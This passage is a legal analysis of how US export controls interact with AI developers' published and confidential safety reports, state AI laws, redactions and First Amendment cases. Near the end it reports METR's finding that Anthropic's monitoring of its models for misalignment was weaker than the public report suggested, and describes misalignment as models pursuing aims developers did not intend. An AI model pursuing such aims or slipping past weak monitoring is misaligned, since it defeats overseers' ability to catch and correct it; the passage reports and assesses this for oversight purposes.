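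The EAR has a separate rule against knowingly assisting a biological weapons programme, so an American who posted a protocol to help a particular programme probably could not rely on the exclusion. An ordinary safety report is very different from such a post.

### Encryption software, gun files and classified information

One of the two exceptions in section 734.7, paragraph (b), keeps published encryption software in ECCN 5D002 under the EAR, apart from some object code whose source code meets separate conditions. The exception could matter for a report on cyber risk because 5D002 also covers software that breaks encryption. If a developer's system card included the code of such a program written by a model, publishing the card might not free the code from control. Paragraph (b) would not apply to a written explanation of the same attack, because that is technology, not software.

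Notes to the EAR exclude a printed book of encryption source code from the regulations, but not the same code in electronic form. BIS left these notes unchanged in 2016.

Under paragraph (c), a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it openly. No safety report needs to include such a file. But the exception shows that BIS is willing to control openly posted material when a machine can turn it directly into a weapon, and a future rule could treat some model weights similarly.

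The exclusion never covers classified information. BIS defines "unclassified" by reference to the presidential order on classification, so information classified under that order stays classified even if a developer posts it. A company that tests a model with an agency's classified material has to consider secrecy law before export law.

### The State Department's stricter rule

The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain". The main difference is the State Department's position on who may put it there.

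In June 2015, the State Department proposed a new definition of public information that would have included posts on public websites. But the proposal, as quoted by Export Law Blog, excluded information that someone had made public without authorisation from the department's export control office, the Pentagon's Office of Security Review or another listed federal body. Another post on the blog quotes the department's claim that this requirement was "not new" and calls the arrangement a Catch-22, because people can export public information freely but information becomes public only after the government approves its release.

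State had some basis for claiming that approval was already required, because the existing definition of "public domain" included public release after approval by the responsible federal agency. But the definition also listed ordinary routes such as bookshops and libraries without mentioning approval, so critics could reasonably say that State was adding a condition. BIS received thirty comments opposing State's provision and replied that they concerned the ITAR, because BIS's own definition of "published" had no such requirement. State left the definition of "public domain" out of its 2016 changes and planned a separate proposal.

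A developer should therefore get approval before posting anything that might be ITAR technical data. For example, the EAR exclusion would not cover a passage on making a pathogen more lethal, but the developer can usually leave such a passage out of its summary.

### Drafts and redacted passages

Dozens of people may read drafts of a system card before a company publishes it, and some may be foreign nationals. Section 734.7 protects drafts that authors send to co-authors, editors or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications. It also protects drafts sent to organisers of open conferences and to researchers doing fundamental research. The author must intend the information to become public if the publisher or organiser accepts it. A company's website is not clearly one of these publications, so an outside evaluator in London who reviews a draft system card may not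 be covered.

The separate exclusion for fundamental research might help. It covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS says that companies, not just universities, can do fundamental research. Under the FAQs, research can still qualify if the company reviews a paper only to check that it won't damage the company's patent rights or reveal proprietary information that the company gave the researchers. If the company can withhold the results, they are subject to the EAR.

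Developers often run their tests first and decide afterwards which results are safe to publish, so many drafts will not yet qualify as fundamental research. That can change once the company clears the text. Under the FAQs, a corporate researcher who is free to publish everything, and intends to, can share it with a Vietnamese colleague before publication. A developer with controlled material in a draft could therefore wait for clearance before sending it to foreign reviewers, provided the work otherwise qualifies as fundamental research.

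Passages that the company cuts stay unpublished. If a developer posts eight steps of a ten-step protocol and withholds the two most dangerous, the eight steps are outside the EAR, but the other two may still be controlled. Withholding them is not an export, but emailing them to a specialist in India might need a licence. Similarly, under the FAQs, if researchers remove findings from a paper because of security concerns, only the removed findings become subject to the EAR. The decision is not retroactive, so it does not make earlier exports unlawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) applies the same principle to a company that decides to keep research results restricted or proprietary.

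The EAR's exclusion for published information gives developers an incentive to publish even when secrecy would be safer. A developer that publishes a whole protocol faces less legal risk than one that withholds the dangerous steps and then discusses them with foreign colleagues.

### Could an is-informed letter stop a publication?

A letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June 2026 could cover a named model's unpublished test results. If BIS could justify the restriction, the letter could bar the developer from emailing those results abroad. It is much less clear whether it could bar the developer from posting them publicly.

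BIS could argue that the results were still subject to the EAR when the letter arrived, and that its FAQs do not bind it. The developer could reply that posting the results makes them public, so under BIS's own interpretation the EAR do not cover the transaction. The developer has the better argument, given what BIS said in 2016. But a company facing criminal penalties might still withhold the report until a court ruled.

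It seems doubtful that the exclusion could have helped Anthropic in June, since the company had offered access to its models without publishing the weights. Harvard Law Review nevertheless calls the exclusion a "plausible out", describing it as an exception for widely disseminated software. The exclusion fits Anthropic's system card much better. It would also fit weights that a developer posted for anyone to download, which is why the AI diffusion rule exempted published weights.

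BIS's more reliable option would be to amend section 734.7, as it did for gun files. It could add an exception for the weights of certain models, or for detailed results of biological tests, without taking public comments first. An exception for written test results would raise a much more serious constitutional problem than one for gun files.

### The encryption cases

Requiring Americans to get a government licence before they publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume violates the First Amendment. Harvard Law Review argues that the exclusion for published information and the exemption for informational materials in sanctions law both reflect First Amendment values. The exclusion also lets BIS avoid most constitutional disputes over publishing. People sued when the government denied the exclusion to encryption software in the 1990s.

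As a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He wanted to share it, but export rules restricted him from doing so. In August 1997, Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, held that the rules on encryption were an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but put her order on hold during the appeal.

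A Ninth Circuit panel (1999) upheld her decision two to one. The majority held that the First Amendment protected source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas, but did not hold that all software is speech. The licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm time limit on the whole process and no proper court review.

Less than five months after the victory, on 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a new appellate ruling. Lawyers can still use the panel's reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

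Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he wanted to post encryption programs on his website, which the rules treated as an export, and feared that he might have to keep foreign students out of his class. When he asked, the government told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that an electronic copy might need a licence.

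In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had ruled against Junger on the view that source code is mainly functional and expresses little. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can understand even though most people can't read it. The code's practical function did not remove the protection, but it made it easier for the government to justify regulation.

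The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without striking down the export rules, so that the trial judge could decide whether Junger could still challenge them after the government amended them. A third case, brought by Philip Karn, also went back to a trial court because the law had changed, according to Camp's *Code as Speech*.

People sometimes overstate these cases. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on regulating open models, says that "longstanding First Amendment protections for code as speech" create real barriers to restrictions. *Junger* supports part of that claim, but it binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and neither case produced a lasting appellate ruling that an export rule was unconstitutional.

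A safety report has a better claim to protection than Snuffle did. It is written in English for people to read, so a court could treat a ban on publishing it as a restriction on speech without first deciding whether code is speech. The government might still be able to defend a narrow ban on a passage that would let readers make a weapon, but it would have much more trouble defending a licence requirement for everything a company writes about a model.

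### Are model weights speech?

Constitutional protection is less clear for weights. In an essay for Lawfare, Rozenshtein argues that weights are only instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also calls source code "far more expressive than opaque model weights". It argues that courts should generally be fairly deferential when reviewing restrictions on dangerous models, often applying intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a restriction must serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

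Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because they model expressive activity and developers make them from human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The essay accepts that the point is contestable and that governments could still regulate AI systems.

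Rozenshtein's argument fits *Junger* better. A programmer can read source code and learn how someone solved a problem, but nobody can learn much by reading a list of a trillion numbers. Still, researchers share weights so that others can study how a model works, and a court might see that as an exchange of ideas even though examining the file takes software. Courts also have other constitutional and statutory limits to consider. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

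Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before courts settle the question. This is sensible for a government that wants its rules to last, because a court could strike down a system without those protections if it later decided that weights are speech.

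In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that film censors decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge promptly review their decisions. A licensing system for model weights could include the same protections and also set clear criteria, so that developers would know in advance which models needed a licence.

Lutnick's June letter would fare poorly under these standards if courts treated weights as speech. It had no end date, and the presumption of denial for such licences puts the burden on the developer. ECRA also exempts BIS's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

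## Can a confidential report to a state official or auditor be an export?

A confidential report can be an export if it contains controlled technology and a foreign national reads it. Sending the report to an American agency or audit firm is not in itself an export. The risk is greatest in Illinois, where from 2028 an outside auditor will see far more than any state official does.

In one respect a confidential report is riskier than a public one, because the exclusion for published information does not cover it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required developers to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, and the exclusion does not cover those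 summaries. The change matters for export law only if a summary contains controlled technology, which few summaries need to.

### The deemed-export rule

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export. A release can occur when a foreign person visually inspects something that reveals the technology, or through a spoken or written exchange. Briefing an official by phone can therefore be a release, but giving her permission to open a file is not one until she looks at its contents.

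A California state agency is not a "foreign person" under BIS's definition. The definition also excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (people with green cards) and "protected individuals", who include refugees and people granted asylum. An engineer who has worked in California for ten years on a temporary visa is still a foreign person. The term covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

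A release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese citizen later became a permanent resident of Canada, a release to him in Chicago is an export to Canada. The State Department's ITAR are stricter and count every country where the person has held citizenship, so under those rules a release to him would also be an export to China.

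BIS's guidance page *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that a deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the foreign national's country would need one. Most foreign nationals can therefore read EAR99 information, such as ordinary test scores, without a licence.

The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code. This makes sense if the aim is to control know-how, because reading source code shows how a program was built, while running the program shows what it does. If an Indian employee of an audit firm runs a developer's compiled testing software in Chicago, the developer has not made a deemed export, but it may have made one if she reads the source code. Sending object code abroad is still an ordinary export. Encryption software has its own definition of export, under which a transfer inside the United States counts only if the software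 goes to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate.

### Sending the file

Under section 734.18 of the EAR, a transfer of technology between two people in the United States is not an export, provided the recipient is not a foreign person. A developer in San Francisco therefore does not need a licence exception to file a report with a state agency in Sacramento.

A developer might want a license exception for a state agency's foreign employees, but the EAR has none written for them. Its exception for governments, called GOV, covers federal agencies and some foreign governments, but not U.S. states. The developer would have to rely on whatever exception applies to the particular technology and country.

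The file could also pass through a foreign server on its way to Sacramento, or sit on one afterwards. Section 734.18 says that sending, taking or storing technology this way is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- the technology is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it;
- the encryption meets a federal standard, FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

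Data crossing the internet does not count as stored. "End-to-end" means that the file stays encrypted from the sender's secure network to the recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it.

Suppose a state hires a contractor to run its reporting portal, and the contractor uses a server in Ireland. If the server holds only encrypted files that the contractor can't open, the developer has not exported anything to Ireland. If the server decrypts each upload to scan it for malware, the contractor has the key and the developer loses the exclusion. A padlock in the browser shows only that the connection to the server is encrypted, so the developer can't use it to tell which case applies.

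Encryption protects the file in transit, but not once someone opens it. A developer that gives a foreign official the password, knowing she will use it to read controlled technology, needs the same authorisation as if it had handed her the document.

### Who can read the state filings

The three states protect the filings in similar ways, but New York gives its officials more room to share them.

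| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who may read internal-use summaries | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" | Those with "a specific need to know" |
| Who else may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
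| Who else may receive internal-use summaries | No provision | "Other governmental entities" | No provision |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, reports the office passes on | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |

None of these rules restricts access by nationality. An analyst at the Office of Emergency Services may have a good reason to read a summary and still be a foreign person under the EAR. A developer that puts controlled technology in a filing would have to ask the agency who will read it, and may not get a useful answer.

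If an official later shows the filing to a foreign colleague, the official makes the release. The developer's own transfer to an American agency was not an export. But BIS could still pursue a developer that knew a foreign national would read the filing, or that deliberately avoided finding out.

For routine filings, the easiest solution is to include less detail, since incident reports and quarterly summaries don't have to contain laboratory protocols.

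The 24-hour notice of imminent danger is harder, because a health agency might need technical detail long before BIS could approve a licence. In that case, the developer should ask to give the details to an official who is a US citizen or permanent resident.

### Requests from an attorney general

If California's attorney general suspected that a developer's published summary was misleading, the attorney general could use ordinary investigative powers, such as a subpoena, to get the full test records behind it. Controlled technology is most likely to be in those records. SB 53 gives the attorney general no special right to demand them, whereas SB 1047 would have created such a right for unredacted protocols.

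The exemption from public-records requests in California's SB 53 does not cover such records. Keeping them confidential would require another rule, such as an exemption for investigative files. If the case went to trial, the developer might also have to ask the judge to seal them.

The same export rule applies to employees who report dangers to the attorney general. SB 53 bars their employer from silencing or punishing them, but it does not give them a federal export licence. An employee who gives raw test logs to a foreign-national investigator could make a deemed export, even if the company played no part in it.

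In Illinois, the attorney general and the emergency management agency receive a redacted audit report. But the General Assembly also exempted any unredacted version "in the possession of" either office from public-records requests. Legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one.

### New York's sharing rule

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not limit "governmental entities" to American ones. If New York's office sent a filing containing controlled technology to a regulator in London, that would be an actual export, so the nationality of individual readers would not be the only concern. Nothing suggests that the office plans to send filings abroad, and it could rule this out in its own regulations.

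Sharing reports with other states also creates a confidentiality problem. New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public-records law, but it can't control what another state's law requires. Officials who adopted Narayan's proposal for a national exchange of reports would need to check each recipient's rules before sharing.

The act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries of them to the office is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the documents required by section 1421 are public and exempting them would serve no purpose. A developer filing sensitive information might still want the legislature to correct the reference.

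### The Illinois auditor

California nearly had an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. An earlier version of SB 53 included one that would have started in 2030.

Illinois lets developers impose security rules on the auditor, such as a ban on copying. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but don't prevent a deemed export, because the release occurs when a foreign national reads the document. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent one either. In an example from BIS, a company shares proprietary technology with a university under a non-disclosure agreement, and a licence may be necessary before a foreign national sees it. The agreement is part of the reason a licence may be needed, because it keeps the information from counting as public or as fundamental research.

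Suppose an American audit firm sends four people to a developer's office in San Francisco in 2028. One is a Russian citizen with a green card, and the others are nationals of Canada, India and China on temporary visas. The test records include a complete, unpublished protocol for growing a virus on the control list. The protocol is production technology under ECCN 1E001. Giving it to the firm is not an export, because the firm is incorporated in the United States, but the developer has to consider each reader separately.

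The Russian citizen can read the protocol without a licence because he is a permanent resident of the United States and therefore not a foreign person under the EAR.

The Canadian and the Indian can probably read it too, depending on the virus. Both countries belong to the Australia Group, but the developer must check whether BIS's relief for members covers this protocol and whether anything else in the folder is on the list for another reason. For example, the developer might be able to show an unpublished chip design to the Canadian but not to the Indian.

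China is not in the group, so the Chinese national needs a licence before she sees the protocol. Until she has one, she also has to leave the room when her colleagues discuss it, because a conversation can be a release. She can still work on the rest of the audit, including the developer's governance records and most of its test scores. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada after acquiring her Chinese citizenship, the developer would apply the rules for Canada instead.

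The answers would change if BIS had sent the developer an is-informed letter covering its test results. It is also unsettled whether letting the auditors use the model would be an export, though no known order now requires a licence for that access.

Keeping the Chinese auditor away from the folder probably would not violate the Illinois act. The act gives access to the "third party", which is the firm, and three of the firm's four people may be able to read the protocol. The act's list of permitted security rules is also open-ended, so a restriction based on export law seems to fit. The developer's position would be weaker if the excluded auditor were the team's only virologist, because the firm might then be unable to judge whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

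Replacing her could be difficult. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. The audit firm also can't hire only US citizens, because the federal law that defines "protected individuals" bars discrimination in hiring and also protects refugees and most permanent residents.

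### Applying for a licence

To get a licence for the Chinese auditor, the applicant would send BIS details of her passport, visa, education, employment history and any military service. BIS asks applicants to explain every gap in the CV. A separate letter would describe the technology, where she would see it, what she would do with it and how the applicant would keep her from accessing anything else.

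BIS's stated policy is to approve such applications if its rules for the person's home country allow it, there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people, and the applicant accepts its conditions. The standard conditions limit her access to the minimum she needs for the job. She must certify in writing that she understands the terms and will get any authorisation the EAR require before passing the technology on. The licence normally lasts two years, long enough for two annual audits, if her visa remains valid.

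BIS wrote this guidance for companies that want to share technology with their own employees, and BIS warns that parts of it may not suit other situations. An auditor must be independent of the developer, so the two companies would need to agree on who applies and who keeps the records.

An audit firm outside the United States would face different rules. If a firm in London is authorised to receive the protocol, section 734.20 lets it share the protocol with some employees of other nationalities without a separate licence for each. For an employee from a country outside a group of close US partners, one option is to have her sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen her for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a home there. The firm must keep the screening records for at least five years. A Chinese national who passed the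 screening might therefore be able to read the protocol in London without her own licence, but she would need one if she worked at an American firm in San Francisco.

### Technology control plans

Companies usually manage these risks with a technology control plan, a written set of measures to keep controlled technology away from people who aren't allowed to see it. BIS asks for a description of the plan in a deemed-export application, but a company can use one without applying for a licence.

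For the audit in San Francisco, the developer would have a specialist mark the controlled passages. It would then ask the audit firm for each person's immigration status and most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The developer would put the marked documents in a separate encrypted folder and give the password only to the people it had cleared, who would read them in a room that the Chinese auditor could not enter. It would log who opened each file and have everyone sign the rules before starting.

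A licence is still necessary even with the plan. The plan keeps the Chinese auditor away from the protocol until BIS approves her access. After approval, it still keeps her away from any other controlled files.

Most of the cost is staff time, especially for specialists to mark documents. A large developer already restricts access to its weights and its most dangerous test results, and Latham & Watkins suggest adapting such procedures for auditors. The audit firm may also have to send extra people or have one specialist do work that two would normally share. If the developer marks too much, it will keep qualified auditors from seeing records that no export rule covers.

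## What may developers redact, and is that enough?

All three state laws let developers redact the documents they publish, for reasons broad enough to cover any export-controlled technology those documents are likely to contain. This permission is probably enough for developers, but readers have more reason to worry, because developers decide what to remove and, in California and New York, nobody routinely compares the published text with the original.

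### The wording of California's clause

Under section 22757.12(f) of California's SB 53, a developer that publishes documents "to comply with this section" may redact them. The clause allows five grounds. A redaction must be "necessary" either for complying with "any federal or state law" or for protecting US national security, public safety, or the developer's own cybersecurity or trade secrets.

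The word "publishes" limits the clause to frameworks and transparency reports. Martinez infers that developers cannot redact what they send only to officials, such as summaries of risks from internal use. But developers write these summaries themselves, so they can leave out a laboratory protocol rather than redact it.

Developers can do the same in public, because a transparency report needs only summaries. On a natural reading, a company must explain missing details only if it cut them from the report itself. If it summarizes its virology tests in one paragraph and never includes the protocol, it has redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. Companies can therefore avoid explaining redactions by writing shorter reports.

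"May" gives permission and imposes no duty. A company that posts a dangerous method does not break this clause, whatever other laws it breaks.

SB 53 does not define "necessary". Suppose a system card reports that a model fixed a failed experiment by changing one condition. Deleting that condition would protect public safety, but it would be much harder to argue that deleting the whole biology chapter is necessary, since the scores in it would not help anyone grow a virus.

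The trade-secret and cybersecurity grounds cover only the developer's own secrets and security. The trade-secret ground therefore does not obviously cover an outside evaluator's private question set. Martinez suggests that a developer could argue that other laws require it to protect the evaluator's secrets, but thinks it is uncertain which justifications would be good enough. The cybersecurity ground also does not cover a flaw in another company's web browser, though keeping the flaw secret until that company fixes it would protect public safety.

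SB 53 doesn't define "public safety" or "national security". A developer can redact information on national security grounds even if it is unclassified and no federal agency has objected to its release.

### Redacting to comply with export law

The EAR are federal regulations with the force of law, so "any federal or state law" should include them. But a redaction must be "necessary" to comply with that law, and publishing unclassified technology does not normally break the EAR. They therefore do not require a developer to cut a virus protocol from its system card. The developer could still lawfully redact the protocol, but should cite public safety rather than the EAR.

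Export law would be a sound reason to redact in a few cases. The State Department expects people to get its approval before they publish technical data about military items, and the EAR still covers some published encryption software. A developer could also cite an is-informed letter covering its unpublished test results, though such a letter might not be able to stop the developer from publishing them.

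Export law can apply to a confidential filing, because a foreign national may read it, but the redaction clause doesn't cover such filings. California's clause thus lets developers cite the EAR mainly where the EAR do not stop them from publishing, and doesn't help them where they might need a licence. Most filings are short enough that this isn't a problem. The exception is the 24-hour notice of imminent danger, where an agency may need technical detail and the developer has no express right to withhold any.

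### Who decides, and who can check

The developer decides what to redact. It needs no advance approval and does not have to send the original to anyone.

A developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, as far as its reasons for redacting allow. If it removes two steps from a laboratory protocol, it could explain in one sentence that they would help a reader grow a dangerous virus. If it redacts a passage about a hole in its own security, it can be vaguer, since a precise description would help a thief find the hole.

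The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general investigates. Safety staff could report a redaction that they reasonably believe breaks the law.

If the attorney general thought a redaction was unjustified, they would probably argue that the company had failed to publish a "compliant document". A large developer could face SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text leaves open whether ten bad redactions in one report make one violation or ten. If the company had redacted a safeguard's failed tests but left in the successful ones, the attorney general could also invoke the ban on misleading statements.

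For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while breaking export law can lead to criminal charges. A cautious lawyer who is unsure about a passage therefore has a reason to cut it.

### How the other laws compare

New York copied California's clause almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois did the same in SB 315. Two earlier texts took a different approach.

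The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let a developer redact its safety protocol only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or "confidential information pursuant to state and federal law". It did not list national security or the developer's cybersecurity as grounds for redaction. It is debatable whether the confidential information ground would have covered export-controlled technology, since the EAR restrict who may receive technology but do not declare it confidential. But the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted protocol and checked what the developer had hidden.

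The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, came closest to naming export controls. It let developers redact information "otherwise controlled by state or federal law". It also let state officials ask for a fuller copy of the safety protocol, with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law".

That arrangement would have handled confidential disclosures well, because officials could have read a company's trade secrets while the company withheld any passage it needed a federal licence to show them. The amended act dropped the arrangement, and neither California nor Illinois has an equivalent.

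| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public safety | Yes | Yes, for risks the developer can reasonably predict | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| National security | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other laws | Information confidential under state and federal law | Information that state or federal law makes confidential or otherwise controls | Compliance with any federal or state law | Compliance with any federal or state law |
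| Privacy of employees and customers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to explain redactions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who has a right to the unredacted text | Attorney general and auditor | State officials, except for what federal law requires the developer to withhold | Nobody | Auditor, from 2028 |

The Illinois auditor could make a difference because the redaction rule is in the same section of SB 315 that the auditor has to check. An unnecessary or unexplained redaction is therefore a deviation that the auditor should report if it is material. A developer will probably post one version of its system card for the whole country, in which case the auditor would in effect also be checking the redactions that readers in California and New York see.

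The developer can then redact the auditor's report. Illinois officials receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access, the developer can still withhold passages on the same five grounds. The officials might learn that the auditor objected to a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

New York's redaction clause covers documents that developers publish under section 1421, but section 1429 lets the new oversight office consider further publication requirements. The existing clause would not clearly apply to those, so the office would need to repeat it in any rule that adds them.

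### What Anthropic has withheld

Anthropic's redactions are unusually easy to study because METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of several of Anthropic's reports. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI may redact for different reasons.

In October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. METR (2025) says Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic did much the same in February 2026 with a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and METR (2026) covered the redactions in its review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* counts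 five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of another report that month.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several kinds of risk and has a section on the scope of its redactions. One chapter concerns misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version.

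They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

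Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. The public therefore learned that the withheld examples mattered, but still has to rely on METR's judgment of how much they mattered.

A chapter on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows a subtler loss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one important indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in research.

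The public sentence matched the central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But a number that is "not yet" two could be 1.2 or 1.97, and a reader would worry more about the higher number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

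METR also studied the speed-up itself, with much wider access to Anthropic's data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret, and SB 53 allows for this by limiting the duty to explain redactions.

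Anthropic gave a reason for redacting that concerned competitors, which would fit SB 53's trade-secret ground, and did not mention export law. It produces its risk reports under its own safety policy, so SB 53's redaction clause applies to them only if the company publishes them to comply with the act. The reports are therefore better evidence of how a developer uses its own discretion to redact than of how the clause works.

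The August report also contained information a company might have preferred to hide. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

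A lawyer could have argued for redacting that on public-safety grounds while the gap was open. Anthropic reported it four months after the gap had closed, when the information was of little use to an attacker. Waiting is often better than redacting because readers eventually get all the information. But a developer must publish its transparency report by the day it releases the model, even if it hasn't fixed every weakness.

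### The December 2026 cryptography findings

A harder case arose in December 2026, when two developers had results that were important to the public but dangerous to explain. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

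The companies told the federal government about their findings and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The National Security Agency disputed reports that it had asked the companies to pause such research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

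SB 53 probably did not require a public report at that point. The models were unreleased, so no transparency report was due, and discovering a mathematical weakness is not a critical safety incident. If either company had assessed whether its internal use of the model posed a catastrophic risk, it would have to send California a confidential summary of that assessment.

Releasing such a model would raise the question in public. A large developer has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model carries out a very damaging cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that could find a weakness and then use it to break into systems on its own might pose that risk, but one that only helps a mathematician find the weakness does not.

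The developer could report that the model had found unknown weaknesses in widely used cryptography, that the government knew about them, and that it was withholding the methods to protect public safety and national security. The joint statement already disclosed about this much. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Both examples suggest that a developer can disclose an alarming result without explaining how to reproduce it.

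But when developers withhold their methods, other researchers cannot check the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks openly. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

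*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can test such claims. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys and sign messages. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

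A company could prove a complete break without revealing its method, for instance by signing a message with a key that a sceptic chose as a challenge. That would not work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run. Without such a demonstration, readers of the December statement have to rely on the two companies and the government. They also can't tell how long either company knew about the weaknesses, because the dates are secret.

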